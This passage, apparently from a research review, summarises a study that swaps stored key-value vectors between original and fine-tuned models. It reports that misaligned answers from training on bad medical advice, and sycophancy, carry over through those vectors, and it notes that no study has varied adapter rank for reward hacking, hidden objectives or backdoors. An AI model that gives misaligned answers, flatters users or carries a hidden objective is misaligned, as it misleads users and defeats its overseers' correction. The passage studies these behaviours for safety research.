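*KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) varied the training method while keeping the behaviour the same, and examined how the model produces it. As a model reads a prompt, it stores vectors for each token, which attention uses when the model writes its answer. Loos and Eberle had the original model answer using the fine-tuned model's stored vectors, and the reverse. They tested 12 behaviours in three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, using the standard rank-32 recipe.

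After training on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time, up from 0%. The original model gave them 4.8% of the time when it used the fine-tuned model's stored vectors for both the prompt and the answer. Sycophancy also carried over, but skills such as converting text into structured records mostly did not. Much of the effect came from a few tokens that were identical in every training example, such as those of the system prompt. These tokens also precede unrelated questions, which could help a behaviour spread to them.

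Models trained with higher learning rates or full fine-tuning relied less on the stored vectors. Their habits, such as always answering in German, could come either from the vectors or from the changed weights alone. Training settings can therefore change how a model produces the same outward behaviour. A habit with two sources might be harder to remove, but Loos and Eberle did not test this by training their models further.

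No published study appears to have trained reward hacking, sycophancy, a hidden objective or a backdoor at several ranks and then measured how far it spread or how long it lasted. One paper uses rank 32 and another uses rank 64, but these choices reflect convention rather than experimental evidence. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* justifies adapting all linear layers by citing advice from Thinking Machines, but that advice comes from experiments on how well adapters learn ordinary tasks.
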